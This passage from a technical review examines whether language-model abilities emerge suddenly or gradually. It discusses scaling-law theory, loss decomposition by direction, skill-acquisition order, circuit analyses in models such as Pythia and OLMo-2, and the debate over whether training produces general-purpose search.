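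Wang and colleagues also show tokens whose loss fell at similar times in three runs with different random seeds, so those drops are less likely to be noise. But an S-curve can be shallow or steep, and they use it as a convenient summary without claiming that learning follows it exactly. Each fitted curve also has only one drop, so it would miss the separate steps of a token that improves several times. Michaud and colleagues thought tokens usually improve this way.

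Wang and colleagues used the midpoints to give a model more of the texts whose tokens were due to improve in the next stretch of training, and its validation loss fell 11% faster. This is causal evidence that the timing of the drops matters for training, though the same method could also work if models learned each token gradually.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The power law in the average loss comes from the power law in the frequencies, and the sudden steps are optional. Suppose that the excess loss on skill $k$ declines gradually as the model sees more examples of it, following some function $f$ of $D\,p_k$. The average excess loss is then

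$$\sum_k p_k\, f(D\,p_k) \propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$$

as long as $D$ is large and $f$ falls towards zero quickly enough. To see why, replace the sum with an integral and measure $k$ in units of $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$. The shape of $f$ then affects only a constant factor. A step function gives the quantization model, but a gentle slope gives the same exponent. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) reaches the same exponents for both data and model size with a theory in which networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

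The skills don't have to be equally useful either. If rarer skills reduce the loss by more when they apply, the loss curve is still close to a power law, with a small logarithmic correction. However, the evidence that skill frequencies follow a power law is indirect, because researchers have no agreed list of skills to count.

In the original theory, parameters and data limit the number of skills separately, but in practice developers can use more of one to make up for less of the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adapts the theory so that the two limit the number of skills jointly. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the theory to suggest why an architecture that can carry out more kinds of computation also improves smoothly at predicting text. Both papers show that the theory is useful to people who build models, but neither use requires finding the skills inside a network.

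### Splitting the loss by direction

The loss on a token that depends on several skills may not drop suddenly even if the model learns each skill suddenly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) therefore splits the loss both by token and by the direction in which training moved the weights, using a method called Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

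One can picture a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Each training step moves the point a little. For a small step, the change in a token's loss due to movement along one direction is approximately

$$\text{change in loss} \approx \text{slope of the loss in that direction} \times \text{distance moved}$$

Suppose the point moves 0.1 along each of two directions, and a token's loss has a slope of −2 in the first and +1.5 in the second. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.15. The token's loss falls by only 0.05 overall, which hides most of the improvement from the first direction.

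Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions in which the model's overall loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints, and added a correction for the curvature. For each token, they summed the changes in loss along each direction over training. They then grouped tokens whose curves for a given direction looked alike.

They first tried this on a small transformer that was learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the answer digits by ordinary loss, the clusters largely separated the thousands, hundreds, tens and ones. But at most about half of the digits in any cluster needed a carry from the column to the right. With POLCA, which was given no information about carrying, 97% of the digits in the best cluster needed a carry.

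Kangaslahti and colleagues also looked for breakthroughs after step 1,000, by which time the ordinary loss had levelled off. They found breakthroughs in 35.5% of the POLCA clusters and in none of the clusters based on ordinary loss. This figure is better evidence of when the changes happened than of how sudden they were, because they locate a breakthrough at the point where a curve bends most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The evidence that some of the changes were sudden comes from the plotted curves.

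The choice of directions mattered too. With random directions, carries still made up 90% of the best cluster, but only 3% of the clusters had a late breakthrough.

In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the clusters followed grammatical patterns. One contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The clusters' ordinary loss fell smoothly, while the part due to a single direction changed suddenly. Of the 26 directions that the researchers kept, 22 had at least one cluster that fitted a simple description based on parts of speech.

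It is less clear that these changes correspond to new abilities. As in the example with two slopes, a decline along one direction can largely cancel a gain along another, so the model's predictions may hardly improve. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues also discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it, which were about half of all tokens on average. They did not disable parts of the network to test whether a direction corresponds to a circuit. The attention experiments on BERT and Pythia are stronger in this respect, because researchers altered the attention patterns and the abilities changed.

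### Whether skills appear in a fixed order

The quantization model treats skills as independent and orders them by how often they are useful. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider this too simple in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, because some skills are built from others. Their "implicit curriculum hypothesis" holds that models acquire skills in a stable order, learning component skills before the skills that combine them.

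They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as forming a plural or translating a word, and 38 composite ones, such as translating a word and then putting it in capitals. They followed models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, for up to the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a skill as present from the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

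The order was similar across models. With a threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. Copying and simple questions about pronouns came early, followed by changing the case of letters, then word forms, then translation. Even two models trained on very different mixtures, one mostly natural language and the other rich in code, had a correlation of 0.87.

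In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task appeared no earlier than its parts. This is weaker evidence that the task depends on those parts than it seems, because errors compound. A model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, independently, gets both right only 72% of the time. It would pass the 80% threshold on the parts before the composite task even if it had learned them all at the same time.

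In the other 22 cases, the composite came before at least one of its parts. Some of these reversals may come from the way Liu and colleagues tested the parts. In all three cases where a composite came before both parts, one part was naming a first letter. Their example of that task on its own uses a whole sentence, while the composites use single words.

The stable order also depends on using a fixed threshold. The average correlation fell to about 0.5 when Liu and colleagues instead set the threshold at a given fraction of each model's own best score. They argue that this relative measure is misleading because a weak model can quickly reach half of a very low best score.

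The researchers could also predict how a model's accuracy on a composite task would develop without testing the model on that task during training. They compared the model's function vector for the task (an internal summary of what the task is) with those for other tasks, and assumed that similar tasks would have similar learning curves. The predictions accounted for 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. But the other tasks included close variants of the composite task, such as the same translation in lower case. When the researchers used only the simple tasks, the average error rose by more than 13 percentage points.

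We can't learn much from these results about whether skills appear suddenly, because Liu and colleagues scored every task by exact match and sampled only about 20 checkpoints per model. With those methods, a gradual improvement and an abrupt one could look the same. The results do suggest that frequency alone doesn't fully predict what a model will learn next.

### Two inferences that fail

Loss can fall smoothly even when sudden changes are happening inside the network. In the quantization model, average loss follows a power law although the network learns each skill in one step. This leaves a gap in Schaeffer and colleagues' argument about GPT-3's arithmetic. They apply the power law for average loss to the digits of a sum, but in the quantization model, the loss on digits that need a single skill drops all at once while the average still follows that law. Researchers therefore have to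 measure on the sums themselves whether the probabilities of the right digits rise smoothly.

Conversely, a sharp jump in a score doesn't prove that a discrete mechanism caused it. When an answer counts as correct only if every token is right, steady improvement on each token can produce a jump in the score. Even a sudden drop in the loss on a single token isn't proof, because the parts of a circuit can improve gradually and only start to help once they work together, as in induction heads.

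A discrete skill can also be very narrow. Michaud and colleagues' definition covers a module that retrieves one fact as well as one that runs an algorithm. In a model trained on children's stories, one of their clusters was predicting "time" after "Once upon a". A neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 could count as a skill, as could a procedure for adding numbers of any length.

Taken literally, the theory implies that a larger model has all the skills of a smaller one plus some rarer ones, and that no skill ever replaces or absorbs another. The network that learned modular addition, by contrast, discarded its memorized answers in favour of one procedure. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that scale might change what networks learn altogether instead of adding to it, and leave that question to studies of the networks' internals.

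## What each reading implies for consolidation

Under either reading, the shape of a score curve is poor evidence about consolidation. If the circuit reading is right about a particular jump, the network may only have gained another heuristic. If the metric reading is right, a general algorithm may still have developed gradually. Disabling parts of a network or testing it on unfamiliar inputs gives better evidence, but the clearest positive result still comes from a small network that learned only modular addition.

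### From a jump to a general planner

Anyone who treats jumps as a sign of consolidation is making an argument with four steps:

1. The score jumped, so a new circuit formed.
2. The circuit carries out a general algorithm.
3. The algorithm displaces the heuristics that the network used before.
4. The same will happen for broad abilities such as planning.

If each step had an 80% chance of being right, given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a 41% chance.

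To attribute a jump in ability to a new circuit, researchers need to find a change inside the network at the time of the jump and show by intervention that the ability depends on it. Induction heads meet this standard in small models, and the attention patterns in BERT and Pythia come close. GPT-3's arithmetic does not meet it, because exact-match scoring could have produced the jump. On multiple-choice exams, part of the jump may come from learning to answer with a letter. When models add longer numbers, a jump between two model sizes may be due only to the random seed. The modular addition network did form a circuit, but it did so thousands of training steps before its test score rose.

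A circuit is general only if it works on inputs unlike those in training. Induction heads can copy pairs of labels that never occurred together in training. The modular addition network can add unseen pairs, though only of the 113 numbers used in training. Pythia's copying heads are a mixed case, since different copying prompts depend on partly different heads. Llama's arithmetic depends on a circuit that seems to consist of narrow rules rather than a general method.

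Showing that a new mechanism displaced an old one requires evidence about both. The modular addition network lost its memorized answers because the general circuit produced the same outputs with smaller weights. The larger OLMo-2 models moved from shortcuts to the correct rule for comparing countries, but in small models trained on the same task, the frequency shortcut only weakened. Chan and colleagues suggest that a model first learns whichever useful strategy is easiest. The frequency shortcut only requires counting single tokens, while comparing areas requires retrieving two facts and using them together. The harder strategy takes over once it reduces the loss more, but there is no obvious reason for training to remove the easier one. Pythia's arithmetic rules accumulated instead of replacing one another. In some small models, memorization even displaced in-context learning, the more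 general method.

None of the eight cases tests planning. The most relevant evidence is that the largest OLMo-2 model seems to have moved to the correct rule separately for countries' areas, people's birth years and universities' student numbers. If consolidation happens one task at a time even for questions this similar, a general planner would require much broader consolidation than this.

### If the jump is an artifact

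Suppose that the scoring rule explains the whole jump. The jump is then no evidence for consolidation, but it is no evidence against it either. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{jump})}{P(\text{not } C \mid \text{jump})} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(\text{jump} \mid C)}{P(\text{jump} \mid \text{not } C)}$$

If exact-match scoring would produce a jump whether or not heuristics consolidated into a general algorithm, a jump is little evidence of consolidation. Someone who gave consolidation a 30% chance before seeing the jump should still give it about 30%. Even if a jump were one and a half times as likely with consolidation as without it, the estimate would rise only to 39%.

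The shape of a curve alone, whether smooth or steep, doesn't show whether a model has learned a general mechanism or many narrow rules. General mechanisms can grow gradually, as the algorithm for modular addition did. A network can also learn an induction circuit without a sudden drop in the loss if researchers supply most of the circuit's parts. Narrow rules can produce a steep rise as they accumulate.

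The eight cases are spread across most of the possible combinations:

| Behaviour | General mechanism | Narrow mechanism | No identified mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | Induction heads; modular addition | Attention patterns in BERT and Pythia | GPT-3's arithmetic, by exact match; multiple-choice exams; longer addition, in single runs |
| Gradual | None | Arithmetic in Llama and Pythia | GPT-3's arithmetic, by edit distance; longer addition, averaged over seeds; country comparison across OLMo-2 sizes |

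Two cases appear twice because their curves change shape with the scoring or averaging. Some other placements are debatable. Pythia's copying heads are not purely narrow, and only Pythia's later checkpoints support calling arithmetic gradual.

The empty cell is only weak evidence that general mechanisms rarely develop alongside gradual behaviour. Researchers often look for a circuit because they saw a jump, so they are less likely to examine an ability that improved slowly. Country comparison might belong in that cell, but nobody has identified the circuit behind it.

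### Whether heuristics are all there is

One fairly common view is that networks contain only heuristics, and that larger networks can do more because they have more heuristics and combine them in more ways. The best argument for this view is that researchers who study how a model performs a task often find narrow rules, as they did in Llama's arithmetic and in OthelloGPT. The view also explains why networks often have backup components that take over when researchers disable the main ones, since training could easily produce several similar rules. If this view is right, models should become very good at some things while remaining bad at others, with fewer sudden leaps in broad ability.

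The strongest objection is that this view rules out almost nothing. Any computation can be broken into simple steps. A computer consists of simple logic gates, but it still runs algorithms. Defenders accept that a large enough collection of heuristics could imitate anything. They reply that the view makes a testable claim, that people will be able to understand the pieces. But that doesn't follow from the pieces being simple, as a computer's logic gates show. One critic suggested making the view testable by adding limits, for example that each heuristic depends on fewer than five others and has fewer than five uses. A defender thought it was too early to commit to such limits.

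The evidence from finished models is also skewed, because simple rules are easier for researchers to find than complex data structures.

Shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, show how hard it is to settle the question from behaviour. When GPT-4 works through them step by step, it does unusually well on shifts of 13, by far the most common in ordinary text, which suggests a memorized rule. But it also does better on small shifts than on large ones, which critics of the heuristics view attribute to a general but error-prone procedure that moves one place at a time. Defenders answer that the model could have a heuristic for moving a letter one place and a limited ability to repeat it. With that reply, the two sides hardly disagree about the mechanism, because a rule that a network can repeat to reach any shift is already a simple algorithm.

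### The case for general-purpose search

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, expects training to produce something much more general. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), he defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a broad range and returns a plan for achieving it. The process need not list complete plans and pick the best. Someone planning a shopping trip might first look for a free hour, because time is scarce, and then choose a shop. A route planner can divide a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle into shorter trips and apply the same procedure to each.

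On this view, search and heuristics work together. One general way to produce a heuristic is to ignore some of a problem's constraints. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the exit roughly indicates which way to try first. This distance is a useful guide for many destinations. A network could therefore learn heuristics for its environment first and a general procedure for using them later. Wentworth thinks a system that discovered such a procedure might improve rapidly, especially if it already had many useful heuristics.

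His main argument is that training favours compact solutions. If a solution depends on fewer parameters, the others can take any value, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one. Suppose each parameter that matters has to lie within a particular tenth of its range. A solution that depends on 90 parameters then takes up ten billion times as much of the space of possible networks as one that depends on 100. When a network faces many different problems, one search procedure may need fewer parameters than a separate set of rules for each. A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, adds that the world often presents problems whose answers nobody could have memorized, which creates direct pressure towards generality.

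The strongest objection, from Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), is that a short program can take a lot of computation to run. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, which takes an average of 3.6 million shuffles for ten items. A network has a fixed amount of computation for each token, so using some of it for search leaves less for heuristics that might give a better answer. Vendrov does expect search in environments with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

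Vendrov also doubts that training selects for compactness, because he thinks weight decay favours small weights, which is not the same as favouring short descriptions. Modular addition fits both accounts, since the general circuit was shorter to describe than a table of answers and also needed smaller weights. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, argues that the two preferences may be roughly equivalent, because solutions with fewer independent features leave more directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss, though he had worked out only part of the mathematics.

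Vendrov argues against compactness on the grounds that researchers could shrink models like GPT-3 only about twofold before performance fell dramatically, so most of the parameters must matter. Bushnaq replies that a twofold reduction already implies enormous freedom, and that free directions may involve combinations of parameters that researchers can't simply delete. LLaMA later outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU, which weakens Vendrov's point somewhat, although Meta trained LLaMA from scratch instead of compressing a larger model.

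Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. Vendrov uses the term only for processes that evaluate many candidates, so he would not apply it to a person who solves a problem by analogy after considering a handful. Wentworth persuaded him that general methods for producing heuristics are a strong reason to expect some kind of search, but he thought the argument from dividing problems into subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same step repeatedly. Standard transformers can't do that within a single pass, but models that reason in writing can do it across passes, because each step they write becomes input for the next. His objection is therefore weaker now than it was in 2022.

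Neither side presents a circuit for search in a trained language model. The arguments from compactness and computation both identify plausible pressures, but they don't establish which is stronger in practice.

### Asking for a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues use the word "emergence" only for systems whose behavior can be predicted from a new and simpler description, so neither a jump nor a surprising ability is enough. Engineers, for example, can predict how water flows from its pressure and total mass without tracking every molecule. By the same standard, researchers should be able to describe a network with a few internal variables and ignore most of the individual weights. Krakauer and colleagues also look for signs such as compressed representations that the network uses, or a procedure from one task that helps with another.

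Their best argument is an analogy to programs that work only when complete. Adding the final loop to such a program makes its performance jump, but nobody would say that the program had reorganized itself. By the same reasoning, induction heads are interesting because a short copying rule describes the finished circuit, not because the loss drops suddenly.

This standard is a better test of consolidation than the shape of a curve. The modular addition network meets it, since a few waves account for most of what the network does. Krakauer and colleagues are less sure about OthelloGPT, because of evidence that it uses a bag of heuristics. They are more persuaded by an image-recognition network whose weights changed from one statistical pattern to another at the same point as its performance changed.

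The main weakness of this standard is that researchers may fail to find a simple description that exists. The algorithm for modular addition is hard to recognize without knowing to look for waves, and large models are much harder to study. Failure to meet the standard is therefore only weak evidence against consolidation. A simple description can also be approximate, and its errors may come from heuristics the network still uses.

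In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) uses a weaker definition of emergence. He calls a neural network's abilities emergent because they arise from interactions among many simple units and cannot be derived from the behaviour of any one unit. He thinks debates about metrics and loss thresholds miss this point. He is right that an ability can belong to the network as a whole, but so can the output of a thousand overlapping heuristics. An ability can therefore be emergent in Havlík's sense without any consolidation.

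### Algorithms that outlast their components

Any general algorithms that form matter more if they last. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied four simple tasks, including indirect object identification, the test with Mary and John.

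In the finished 160-million-parameter model, this takes three steps. One group of heads detects that "John" has appeared twice. A second group uses that signal to direct later heads away from "John". A third group copies the other name to the output or lowers the score of the repeated one.

The heads that performed this task changed during training. One head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task. In a related task, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, one head lost its role near the end of training just as another became better at it.

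Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance depended on each of the three steps, to see whether the algorithm had changed too. The shares stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters used much the same algorithm.

This is good evidence that an algorithm can survive the loss of its parts, but weaker evidence about consolidation, because the researchers worked out the algorithm from the finished model and then looked for it at earlier checkpoints. Heuristics could account for some of the remaining performance at any checkpoint. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks allow a wider range of algorithms and might not show the same stability.

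### Shared components and shared algorithms

A general algorithm should be useful for more than one task, so researchers have looked for circuits that tasks share. For example, the circuits that GPT-2 Medium uses to identify indirect objects and to answer questions about the colours of objects share 78% of their attention heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) accepts such results as proof that models can reuse circuits, but cautions against assuming that they will or won't do so in a new setting.

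Li and Subramani (2026) show in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that shared components can be misleading. They found circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They then disabled each circuit and measured the change in accuracy on every task. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP layers, disabling a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. With a second method for finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points.

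The overlap came mostly from MLP layers that many tasks seem to need. In one Llama model, all six circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mainly attended to the start of the text. Two tasks can therefore share much of a circuit without sharing an algorithm. Addition was a partial exception. Disabling the components that belonged to its circuit but not to another task's reduced accuracy by 95% on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

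Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific. Disabling a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 points more damage than disabling another task's. But different examples of the same task mostly used different neurons. Neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. This is roughly what one would expect if the model used many narrow rules. However, each example's circuit contained a tenth of the model's neurons, and many of these may have had little effect.

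Li and Subramani also tracked the larger components through the training of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. Different examples of a task shared the most components within the first 32 billion tokens, and fewer after that. If training were replacing many rules with one procedure, the overlap would probably grow. But the model performed close to chance on these tasks for most of its training, so it may not have learned any such procedure.

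Results for more specialized heads look more orderly. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studied attention heads whose outputs correspond to words that describe the task. On average, 73% of the heads a model used for a task were the same under two styles of prompt, while unrelated tasks often used different heads. But *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that even a shared head could do different jobs, since a change of task could alter both the facts it responds to and the effect of its output on later components.

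### Telling a general algorithm from a larger set of rules

Accuracy on familiar inputs can't distinguish consolidation from the accumulation of more rules, but three other tests can, at least in principle:

| Test | If a general algorithm took over | If the network only added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse | Most inputs depend on the same neurons or features, doing the same job | Different kinds of input depend on different ones |
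| Ablation across tasks | Disabling the algorithm harms every task that needs it and spares the rest | Disabling a rule harms mainly the inputs that fit it |
| Performance outside the training range | Accuracy declines slowly as inputs get longer or larger | Accuracy collapses beyond familiar inputs |

Researchers have to test for reuse at the right level of detail. Whole MLP layers are too coarse, because almost every task uses them, and single neurons may be too fine, because one algorithm can be spread over many of them. A component can also be active in two tasks without doing the same job in both, so a better test is to copy its activity from one task into the other before the model has computed the answer.

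Researchers who ablate a component across tasks need to include unrelated tasks as controls, because the whole network may depend on that component. To test for displacement, they should also disable the old heuristics before and after the supposed change. If the new algorithm has replaced the heuristics, disabling them should hurt performance much less after the change than before it. Nikankin and colleagues did something close to this in Pythia and found that its narrow arithmetic rules had not become redundant at any checkpoint they examined.

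Inputs outside the training range give the most direct test of generality, because rules fitted to familiar cases are unlikely to work there. A procedure that adds each digit correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would get 96% of 40-digit sums right and 92% of 80-digit sums. Rules fitted to shorter numbers might get almost none of the 80-digit sums right. But failure on longer numbers doesn't prove that a network has only heuristics. The models without position labels in Zhou, Alon and colleagues' study, for example, may have had a sound procedure for adding digits but no reliable way to find which digits to add.
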